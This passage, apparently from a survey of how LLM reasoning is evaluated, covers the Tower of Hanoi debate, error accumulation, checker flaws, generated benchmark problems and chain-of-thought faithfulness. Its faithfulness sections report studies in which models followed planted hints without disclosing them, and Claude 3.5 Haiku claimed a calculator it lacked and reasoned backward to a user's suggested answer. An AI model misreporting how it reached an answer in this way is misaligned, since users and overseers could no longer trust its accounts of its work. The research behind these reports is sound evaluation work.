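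Lawsen's other main objection was about the length of the answers. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. The revised paper drops sizes above 12 disks. But output limits don't explain the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks, because the 255 moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. The first error also came at around move 40. A model that merely stops early leaves an incomplete but legal list, whereas the simulators found illegal moves.

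Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they had the method in some form, but it is weak evidence that they worked it out. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and, as Shojaee and colleagues noted, such solutions are probably in the training corpus. Although Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing and, according to The Decoder, later called his comment a joke full of errors, its point about River Crossing is correct.

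The paper had supporters too, among them the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. mathbabe's blog post *We should not describe LRMs as thinking* (2025) reported that the writer's 16-year-old son needed about three minutes to find a method for any number of disks, and argued that models merely predict the next word of a blog post about the puzzle. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, by someone who had reproduced some of the paper's results, argued against both Marcus and the paper. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, linked to a defence of the paper but saw its experiments as a more thorough version of the trick questions that had long exposed failings in language models.

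Much of this disagreement is about whether a model that makes a mistake in a long list of moves lacks the method. The boy found a method, but he didn't have to write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. Even a small, constant error rate per move can make accuracy collapse as disks are added. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it solves n disks with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1). With p = 0.99, the probability of solving the puzzle is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten.

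*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by numbering ten disks in random order, to exclude memorised solutions, and asking for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the decline fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. Renumbering the disks rules out exact recall of the usual list of moves, but not template recall.

However, errors don't always occur at a constant rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10 disks. Sampling was not the main cause of the failures. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, it collapsed at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

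### What later systems achieved

If accumulated errors cause the collapse, correcting them at each move should prevent it. Splitting the puzzle into stages is not enough by itself. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often got stuck in loops of legal moves.

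Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate model call for every move and added voting. Their system, MAKER, samples answers for the next move until one is k votes ahead of all others, and discards answers whose format suggests confusion. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same move, the right move wins with probability

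pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, this gives about one error in 970,000 moves. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of a perfect run is about 34%. Raising k to 4 increases that chance to 99%. MAKER completed more than a million moves with no errors, using relatively small models without long written reasoning.

Voting fails when a model usually chooses the wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this in Checker Jumping, where most steps had almost no errors but a few had error rates above 50%, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake. Their system collects several answers at each step. If these disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system chooses the next move by a vote among the predictions. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes at least 323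 moves, in 80% of runs. The collapse reported in the 2025 experiments came at four of each colour, or 24 moves.

Pushkin and Abbé put the solution strategy in the prompt, so their result shows that a model can reliably carry out a long procedure with help, but not whether it could find the procedure on its own.

Single models have improved as well. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including all of the original four except Blocks World. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the instances and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, but accuracy still fell sharply at the higher levels. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level. Utsho and colleagues proposed that genuine reasoning would decline gradually with complexity, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But under the formula for accumulated errors given in their paper, a consistent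 procedure with a small error rate also collapses abruptly, so the shape of the curve can't distinguish such a procedure from pattern matching.

### Executing a procedure from the prompt

Puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi have well-known solutions, so a model may recall the procedure. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, May 2026) avoids this problem by writing a new procedure into each prompt. A procedure starts with two numbers, S₁ and S₂. Each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values, for example S₆ = S₅ × S₃, and the model has to return the last value. A program carries out the same steps, and the model passes if its first answer agrees with the program's to three decimal places.

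The researchers tested 15 models, none of them commercial frontier models, on 55,000 procedures. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. It fell by a further 24 percentage points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. Models did much better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where results can become enormous.

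A constant error rate per step explains only part of the fall from 63% to 20% over 90 extra steps. If it explained the whole fall, models would get each step right about 98.7% of the time and so solve 94% of the five-step procedures, far more than they did. Some models did poorly at every length. Others often gave no readable answer, and this became more common as procedures grew longer. Many also wrote fewer steps than the procedure contained.

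Because the procedures and inputs are random, a stored answer is very unlikely to help, so a correct result after 95 steps is good evidence that the model carried out a calculation. It doesn't show much about whether the model can choose a method, since the prompt supplies one. The checker also doesn't test the intermediate results. The researchers only counted step labels such as "Step 5", so they would miss two errors that cancel out and leave the right answer.

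### Where checkers break down

*Translation* affects every checker, because a program first has to extract the answer from the model's text. In MathConstruct, the parser couldn't read many of o3-mini's answers because of their format. Letting the model try again after a format error message raised its accuracy by 15%. Without the retry, the benchmark would have counted many of these format errors as mathematical errors. The problem is harder for step parsers, because a translation may silently correct a wrong step, as in the 16/64 example, or introduce an error into a correct one.

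*A formal statement may not match the intended problem.* Lean accepts this proof:

```
theorem fractions : 16 / 64 = 1 / 5 :=
  rfl
```

The proof `rfl` succeeds if both sides come out the same when Lean calculates them. Here both are 0, because Lean treats plain numbers like these as natural numbers, and division of natural numbers drops the remainder. If the statement had specified fractions, it would be false and have no proof. A statement can also go wrong by assuming too much. For example, any conclusion follows from the assumption that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3. The kernel certifies only that the proof fits the statement, so a person still has to compare the statement with the original problem.

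Benchmark authors do make such mistakes. After further verification in September 2025, Balunović and colleagues dropped five of MathConstruct's 126 problems and corrected the checkers for another five. These ten problems, about 8% of the benchmark, had already gone through automatic tests and review by a second team member.

*Checking code can accept wrong answers.* Suppose a model answers the matrix problem from MathConstruct with a 10 × 10 matrix that has zeros on the diagonal, 10²⁰ in row 1, column 2 and in row 2, column 1, and 1 everywhere else. The answer is wrong because the matrix has rank 10. But the rank function in NumPy, a standard Python library, uses rounded numbers and by default ignores values that are too small compared with the largest ones. It would return a rank of 2, so a checker that relied on it would accept the matrix. A checker that used exact arithmetic would reject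 it.

The Checker Jumping simulator of Utsho and colleagues has a similar gap, but it doesn't let the simulator accept a wrong solution. The rules allow a checker to jump only over one of the other colour, but the printed code tests only that the cell in between is occupied, so a red checker could jump over another red one. Such a jump has the same effect as two legal slides in a row. The puzzle has only two legal solutions, which are mirror images of each other, and neither contains two slides in a row. A sequence with an illegal jump therefore can't reach the goal, though the simulator may report the first error too late.

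The program that Panda and colleagues used to calculate correct answers may have a more serious flaw. As printed in the paper's appendix, it skips any step that causes an error, such as division by zero with ordinary Python numbers. If it can't calculate the last step, it returns the value of an earlier step as the answer. Longer procedures have more chances to divide by zero, so some of the measured fall in accuracy on procedures with division may be due to the program. Procedures that only add, subtract or multiply don't have this problem.

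Only a small share of human reasoning is easy to formalise. Even in competition mathematics, Balunović and colleagues read around 3,500 problems and kept 121, or 3.5%. They dropped many because the solution doesn't involve constructing anything, as with almost all geometry problems. Outside mathematics, nobody has a complete set of rules for testing steps such as a doctor's conclusion that a symptom is probably harmless, or a lawyer's that a delay was unreasonable. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that exact validation may not be feasible in less structured fields.

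Balcan and colleagues therefore study learned verifiers, which are models trained to judge reasoning steps. These can handle ordinary language, but they sometimes accept invalid steps. The problem may also have been in a verifier's training data, in which case the verifier may recognise a familiar solution without checking it.

### A recalled proof passes too

A checker tests whether a solution is correct, and a recalled solution can be just as correct as a new one. The matrix problem comes from a 2012 university competition, and the organisers published a solution online. A model that has memorised the formula (i − j)² can fill in a matrix of any size, so it passes every version of the problem by template recall. Balunović and colleagues treat success on all versions as a sign of understanding, since a person who knows the general solution can solve each one easily, but a model may have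 memorised that general solution.

They also had GPT-4o reword the problems and found that models scored about the same, which they took as a sign of minimal contamination. But a remembered formula or answer is still correct when the problem is reworded.

Stricter checkers also cannot distinguish reasoning from recall. A simulator accepts a list of Tower of Hanoi moves that a model copied from a textbook, and a step parser accepts a memorised argument if each line follows from the ones before. Neither program tests whether the lines produced the answer. Lean's kernel receives a statement and a proof, which are the same whether the model discovered the proof or copied it from Mathlib, Lean's public library of formal mathematics.

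## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A model that already has an answer may write correct steps that lead to it. Researchers call this *post-hoc reasoning*.

A checker can accept written steps that didn't produce the answer. To test whether they did, researchers keep the question the same, change the written reasoning, and see whether the answer changes.

### Cutting, replacing and corrupting the steps

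Suppose a model answers the dolphin problem by writing that 12 remoras remain, that 12 × 12 = 144 inches, that this is 12 feet, and that 12 feet is 20% of 60 feet. A researcher could change 144 to 180 and let the model continue from there. If the model works from the altered line, it gets 15 feet and answers 25%. The table shows this change and three others.

| Change | If the answer is still 20% | If the answer changes |
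|---|---|---|
| Stop after "12 remoras remain" and ask for the answer | The model already had the answer, or did the other steps without writing them | The missing steps contributed, or the sudden stop confused the model |
| Replace all the steps with "..." | The model recalled the answer, or calculated it without writing | The steps contributed, or the unfamiliar dots confused the model |
| Change 144 to 180 | The model ignored the line, or noticed the error and corrected it | An answer of 25% means that the model calculated from the altered line; any other answer may only mean confusion |
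| Reword the steps | The meaning of the steps was enough, or the model did not use them | The exact wording mattered |

*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) applies such tests to single answers. One test replaces everything after step i with filler such as "(...)" and counts the replaced steps as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This criterion is too strict for easy problems. A model that has written "144 inches" may well convert and divide without writing anything more. The last two lines would then be unnecessary, but the model would still have calculated the answer.

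*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) takes 50 correct answers for each model and dataset, then replaces the reasoning with dots or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer. It counts an unchanged answer as post-hoc reasoning. But a model can also keep its answer because it corrected the mistake. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models often recover by expressing doubt and then returning to a correct path. Inserting a wrong fact left their reasoning 45% to 83% longer than the original, depending on the fact's position. A model that repairs an error is using its written steps, so counting its unchanged answer as post-hoc reasoning misclassifies it.

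Suppose a model uses its steps in a share r of cases and repairs the inserted error in a share q of those. The answer then changes in r(1 − q) of cases. If 40% of answers change, the model may use its steps every time and repair 60% of the errors, or it may use them 40% of the time and repair none. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by reading what the model writes after the error, or by making it answer immediately.

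A changed answer is also ambiguous, since strange text alone can change a model's answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses edits that each imply one particular new answer, as 180 inches implies 25%, and counts only the cases where the model gives that answer. This still doesn't show how the model reached its original answer, because a model that had recalled "20%" might follow the edited text when the two conflict.

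Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts step k, deletes the steps after it, and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. Repeating this for every k shows which steps have the most influence.

Rewording the reasoning tests a different possibility, that a model hides information in its choice of words. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reworded increasing amounts of the reasoning. In most tasks, the share of answers that matched the originals rose smoothly as more text was reworded, which would not be expected if a hidden code had mattered.

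### Planting a hint

Researchers can also plant an answer in the question and check whether the model's output acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, and found 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted answer over the correct one. In 11.8% of these cases, or about 1,240, neither the written reasoning nor the answer shown to the user acknowledged the hint.

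The answer alone was much less informative than the reasoning and missed more than half of the cases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. With hints that Young labels "unethical", models acknowledged them only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) also found large differences between model families, and notes that earlier work had found reasoning models leaving hints out of their reasoning.

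An evaluator who runs this test also needs to ask the same questions without hints, because a model that picks a wrong answer at random on a four-option question will pick the hinted one a third of the time.

Planting the hint in the reasoning itself gives a more direct result. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted lines such as "I should avoid Lincoln", and models then largely avoided the name, so the inserted text affected the answer. But the models rarely mentioned this text when asked to explain their answers. Even Qwen3-235B, which disclosed plausible hints fairly often, disclosed only 17.9% of the most extreme ones. Changing a model's written steps is therefore a better way to test whether they affect its answer than asking the model for an explanation.

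A model can quote a hint because it is a sentence in the prompt, but when it recalls an answer from its weights, there is no such sentence to quote. A model that always disclosed hints might therefore still fail to report that it had remembered an answer.

### Training on wrong or irrelevant steps

Models usually do better when they write steps first, but that doesn't show that they use the content of those steps. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

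Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search, and a correct path. The search method, A*, gives each cell n a score f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly takes the one with the lowest score. The record has an entry for each time A* adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, so a program can replay the record and report any illegal step.

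The researchers then trained a second model on the same mazes and correct paths, but swapped the records so that each belonged to a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, and the model with correct records solved 79.9%. The model with swapped records solved 83.3%, although it never wrote a valid record. When the models were trained on another type of maze, swapping the records raised accuracy on cave-like mazes from 62.1% to 95.4%.

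Further training that rewarded correct paths didn't restore the meaning of the records either. In one model already trained on correct records, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1% while the share of valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results show that steps can help even when they aren't about the problem. Why they help is less clear, since writing more tokens gives a model more computation, and even a record from the wrong maze contains information about how cells on a grid connect. The experiment also doesn't show that the model with correct records ignored them. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid record leading to that path. In a separate test, with a model trained on 50,000 mazes instead of 500,000, the figure was 87.9% for searches as long as those in training and 51.8% for the longest ones. But one illegal step makes a whole record invalid, so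 the rest of an invalid record may still have guided the model.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found that training on solutions with wrong answers can also improve models already trained on ordinary text. They trained Gemma-2-2B on 594 GSM8K solutions written by a larger model, all with wrong final answers. Gemma then solved 40% of the test problems, compared with 29% after training on correct solutions written by people. The researchers suggest that the larger model's wording is easier for a similar model to learn from, and that a solution with a wrong answer may contain many correct steps.

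Conversely, a solution with a correct answer can contain bad steps, like crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. The researchers read ten solutions in which the larger model answered correctly and found that four were fundamentally flawed.

The benefit disappeared when the larger model deliberately wrote completely flawed solutions. Gemma-2-2B scored 12% on competition problems before any of this training, 23% after training on solutions with correct answers, and 8% after training on completely flawed ones. The flawed solutions also ended in wrong answers, whereas the swapped records in the maze experiment were followed by correct paths, so some of the damage may come from the answers rather than the steps.

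Neither experiment changed a model's steps while it was answering, so neither shows whether a particular answer depended on them. Both do weaken the inference from better scores to meaningful steps. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the text a model has already written as the state of its work, carried from one computation to the next because the model starts a fresh computation for each token. The tokens may carry that state without meaning to the model what they mean to an English reader.

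### When a problem needs written steps

There is a good argument that a model must use its written steps to solve some problems. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model limited in this way is not expected to solve, in general, problems whose number of dependent steps grows with the input. Such problems fall outside TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Writing out steps removes this limit, because an idealised model that writes t(n) tokens for an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps.

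In a 95-step procedure of the kind Panda and colleagues put in their prompts, each step might multiply or divide the previous result. A model with 60 layers would then have little chance of finishing the calculation before it writes anything, so it would need to write down intermediate results and read them back.

The argument holds only if the model has not stored the answer and the problem has no shortcut. Looking up the stored result of a 95-step calculation takes no more layers than looking up a capital city. A model can also work through a long row of additions in fewer sequential steps than it seems to need, by adding pairs of numbers at the same time.

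If both conditions hold, an evaluator can combine the argument with the tests above. Suppose a model solves new procedures when it writes steps but fails when it must answer at once or when dots replace its steps. The evaluator then changes the written result of step 40, and a program calculates what the final value should now be. If the model gives that value, it is almost certainly using the written numbers to calculate its answer. The same tests would be much less conclusive on a short word problem, because the model may be able to solve it without writing anything.

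### Tracing the computation inside the model

If the answer stays the same no matter how researchers change the written steps, the model may have recalled it or worked it out internally. They have to look inside the network to tell which.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they mapped which features influence one another and the answer. They tested the map by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

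The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the map, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link from the question to "Austin" would not produce this change, so the model was using Texas as an intermediate step. The map also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

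For 36 + 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while the other looked up 6 + 9 in a stored table of single-digit sums to get the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. A step checker would accept that explanation, even though the map shows a different method.

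The stored part of this method is far more general than a stored answer. The same feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

They also traced the computation behind the model's written reasoning. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the map showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. It could not compute the cosine of 23,423, and in one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another case, the user suggested the final answer was 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning to match, which did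 not happen with the square root.

### Removing the weights used for recitation

A trace explains a single answer. Merullo and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead removed part of a model and measured which abilities it lost. They used OLMo-2 7B, whose main training data is public, so they could identify passages the model had memorised.

Their method depends on curvature, which describes how sharply a model's prediction error rises when someone changes its weights. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for components of the weights that many texts use and low for those that only a few memorised passages use. To find these components in a weight matrix W, the researchers averaged aaᵀ and ggᵀ over about 20 million tokens, where a is the signal entering W and g is the gradient of the error at its output. If the first average has eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues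 μⱼ, and the second has eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, then

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,

and the curvature of each component is roughly λᵢμⱼ. They kept the components with the highest values until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the others. They did this in three of the model's layers.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
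| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit could damage one part of a solution and leave the rest intact. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model wrote the same steps before and after the edit and arrived at 20 + 80 + 160 both times, but its final answer changed from 260 to 220. Nothing in the original solution indicates that planning the steps and adding the numbers relied on different weights.

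If a model still does well on a set of problems after such an edit removes most of its ability to recite, recitation probably doesn't explain its score. A drop in its score is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost stored answers or the precise mechanisms it uses to calculate. Merullo and colleagues say they can't yet tell which explains the drop in arithmetic. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so some of the loss may be general damage.

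### Why a trace is not yet a certificate

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Their map comes from the replacement model, which differs from the original, and it doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others. That is why they could not say what made the model use the suggested answer of 4. They also could not rule out that the model had done some calculation of the cosine that their method missed. Similarly, an evaluator who finds no sign of recall in a map can't rule it out, because the recall may be in a part of the computation that the map leaves out.

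The work was also slow. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that it took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, while models can write thousands of words of reasoning on hard problems.

Even a complete trace of how the model produced an answer would not show what was in its training corpus. The Texas step shows that Claude combined two facts on that occasion. The sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin" could still have appeared in the corpus many times, and the direct link from Dallas to Austin may come from such text.

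These methods require access to the model's weights. Outside researchers can use them on OLMo-2 because its developers published the weights. If researchers can reach a model only through a website or programming interface, they have to rely on the developer's own traces or test the model's behaviour. Some developers also hide the full written reasoning, which researchers need to edit for the behavioural tests.

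## Generating new problems by program

Researchers who can't see a model's weights or its full written reasoning can still change the question, as in the whale version of the dolphin problem. Writing new versions by hand is slow, so evaluators often write a program that produces them and computes or verifies the answers. A problem produced this way is a *generated problem*.

### Building a generator

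A generator starts from a template or grammar, which fixes the wording and marks what can vary. A sampler picks names, numbers and sometimes the structure at random, and a solver computes the answer. A renderer writes the problem in ordinary language, and validity checks discard versions that make no sense. This Python program does all of this for problems like the library item:

```
import random

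FRACTION = {2: "half", 3: "a third", 4: "a quarter", 5: "a fifth"}

def generate():
    while True:
        # sampler: numbers and structure
        books = random.randint(20, 100)
        width = random.choice([2, 3, 4, 5])
        shelf = random.choice([150, 200, 250, 300, 400])
        days = random.choices([2, 3, 4, 5], k=random.randint(1, 3))

        # solver and validity checks
        left, whole = books, True
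        for d in days:
            whole = whole and left % d == 0
            left -= left // d
        fits = books * width <= shelf
        exact = 100 * left * width % shelf == 0
        if not (whole and fits and exact):
            continue
        answer = 100 * left * width // shelf

        # template and renderer
        text = f"A librarian puts {books} books, each {width} cm thick, "
        text += f"on a shelf {shelf / 100:g} metres long. "
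        text += f"Readers borrow {FRACTION[days[0]]} of the books. "
        for d in days[1:]:
            text += f"The next day they borrow {FRACTION[d]} of those left. "
        text += "What percentage of the shelf do the remaining books fill?"
        return text, answer
```

The program draws again unless readers borrow a whole number of books each day, all the books fit on the shelf at the start, and the answer is a whole percentage. Here are three problems it can produce:

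1. A librarian puts 60 books, each 2 cm thick, on a shelf 1.5 metres long. Readers borrow a quarter of the books. What percentage of the shelf do the remaining books fill? (60%)
2. A librarian puts 50 books, each 4 cm thick, on a shelf 2.5 metres long. Readers borrow a fifth of the books. The next day they borrow a quarter of those left. What percentage of the shelf do the remaining books fill? (48%)
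3. A librarian puts 80 books, each 3 cm thick, on a shelf 3 metres long. Readers borrow half of the books. The next day they borrow a fifth of those left. The next day they borrow a quarter of those left. What percentage of the shelf do the remaining books fill? (24%)

Leaving out a check can put wrong answers in the answer key. Suppose the sampler draws 50 books and readers borrow a quarter of them. That is 12.5 books, which the solver rounds down to 12. Without the check for whole books, the program could print this problem with an answer based on 38 remaining books.

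The sampler can choose from 81 numbers of books, 4 thicknesses, 5 shelves and 84 sequences of fractions, which makes 136,080 combinations before the checks. A large model could easily memorise them all. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using much larger sets of possible problems. It has 44 tasks with 117 variations, from sorting numbers to Sudoku, and each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. A solver confirms that each problem has only one answer or else lists all the correct ones.

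Other generators start from existing benchmarks. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They confirmed that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers, and they read ten versions from each. After testing the models, they reread any question that fewer than two models had solved.

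Lawrence's *A Ladder of Reasoning* describes RE-IMAGINE, which generates problems without handwritten templates. It translates a problem into code, changes the code, translates the result back into prose, and runs the new code to get the answer. Language models do the translating and can make mistakes, so the researchers also translate problems back into code for comparison and review some by hand.

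*MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) generates the structure of the solution first. Its program picks a type of fact for the answer, such as how many apples Sam has, and a rule of inference that leads to it. It then does the same for each fact the rule requires, until the tree of facts is as deep as the researchers want. The facts at the ends of the branches become the text of the problem. In one example, Isabella has 17 apples, Lucy has 10 more than Isabella, John has 11 and Emily has 19. Lucy has as many more than Sam as Emily has than John. Lucy therefore has 27 apples and Emily has 8 more than John, so Sam has 27 − 8 = 19.

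### Surface, numbers, structure and rules

A new version can differ from the original in several ways. In the original library item, 40 books, each 3 cm thick, stand on a 2-metre shelf. Readers borrow a quarter of the books and then a third of the rest, and the remaining books fill 30% of the shelf.

| Change | New version | Answer | What is enough to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | A grocer sells jars instead of lending books, with the same numbers | 30% | A stored answer that the model can still match to the question |
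| Numbers | 50 books of 4 cm on a 2.5-metre shelf; readers borrow a fifth, then a quarter of the rest | 48% | A stored template |
| Structure | On the third day, readers return 10 books | 45% | A method that can take an extra step, or a template that already includes returns |
| Rules | A metre has only 60 centimetres | 50% | The usual method with one familiar fact replaced |

Surface changes can involve more than new names. LingOly-TOO, a benchmark of puzzles from linguistics olympiads, respells the words of an unfamiliar language by swapping letters consistently. The solver can still work out the grammar from the examples, but a model that knows the language will find its words harder to recognise.

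Changing a problem's structure usually changes its difficulty too. In one GSM-Symbolic question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which gives $24. A third version keeps that change and also takes 25% off any bill above $10, which gives $18. Accuracy fell as Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses, but a pupil who understood the method would also have more chances to make a mistake.

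RE-IMAGINE includes versions of problems that ask what would happen if a stated fact were different. Lawrence reports that models did worse on two-step versions of this kind than on ordinary six-step problems. The number of steps is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, although a question that states a fact and then revises it is also harder to read.

### How much scores have fallen

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, early 2024) turned 2,060 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems for high-school students, into programs. One problem asks for the probability that the two Es are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled. For a word of n letters with two Es, the answer is (n − 2)/n, so here it is 5/7. The program picks a new word and computes the new answer.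 GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

The researchers defined the *reasoning gap* as the percentage by which accuracy falls:

gap = 100 × (A_static − A_functional) / A_static.

A_static is the percentage of original problems a model solves. A_functional is the percentage for which it solves the original and all three new versions. The gap is the percentage drop from A_static to A_functional. GPT-4 scored 25.98% and 10.82%, so its gap was 100 × 15.16/25.98 = 58.35%. Gaps for the other models tested were larger, up to 80.31%. Of the 541 problems GPT-4 solved in every version, 239 had no real variants because the researchers couldn't generalise them. Leaving these out raises GPT-4's gap to about 72%.

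Later reasoning models did much better on a similar test. Hong, Wu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, built RV-Bench from 115 MATH problems and 115 programming exercises from the website LeetCode, which they rewrote as mathematics questions. They generated five new versions of each problem. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | MATH, original | MATH, new versions | LeetCode, original | LeetCode, new versions |
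|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 39.1% | 24.5% | 34.8% | 21.6% |

The reasoning gap can't be calculated from these averages, because it counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version. But DeepSeek-R1 solved all 115 original MATH problems and all five new versions of 85.2% of them, so its gap is 14.8%. It achieved this even though it had to solve two more versions of each problem than GPT-4 did. Part of the improvement over GPT-4 may come from written reasoning, because the 2024 study used simple prompts and warned that better prompting would probably shrink the gaps.

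### A score for memorisation

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, combined accuracy and consistency into one number. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Zoe says, "Noah is a knave," and Noah says, "At least one of us is a knight." Zoe's statement means that exactly one of them is a knight. Noah's statement is then true, so he is the knight and Zoe is the knave. If Noah's statement is changed to "We are both knaves," he must be lying, so he is the knave and Zoe is the knight. A model that repeats a memorised answer to the first puzzle gets the second one wrong.

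Their program generates a puzzle, solves it, and changes a statement or part of one so that the solution is different. The memorisation score is

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR),

where Acc is the share of original puzzles the model solves, and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 54 of the 90 survive the change, CR is 0.6 and LiMem is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. In other words, the model solved 36 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form. A model that solves 10 puzzles and loses 5 of them scores only 0.05, because it solved so few in the first place. A low score therefore suggests reasoning only if accuracy is high.

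The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on sets of up to 1,000 puzzles. Memorisation scores reached about 50% on the training puzzles with eight people, but the models also got better at new puzzles, including ones with more or fewer people than the training puzzles. Both the memorisation score and the consistency ratio rose as training continued.

A model's memorisation score can rise even as it solves more puzzles in both forms. Suppose a model at first solves 40% of its training puzzles with a consistency ratio of 0.2, and later solves all of them with a ratio of 0.5. Its memorisation score rises from 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to 1 × 0.5 = 0.50, and the share of puzzles it solves in both forms rises from 8% to 50%.

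In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. An eight-person puzzle has 2⁸ = 256 possible answers, so guessing would succeed about 0.4% of the time. There are about 10²⁴ such puzzles. The model must have learned something more general than a list of answers. A model that has memorised its training problems may therefore still be able to solve new ones.

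The trained models did much worse when the rules changed. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, the models got almost every puzzle wrong. The researchers suggest that the models kept associating knights with honesty despite the new definition. If so, the failure reflects a strong association, which may come from ordinary stories as well as from memorised puzzles.

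### Other reasons for a drop

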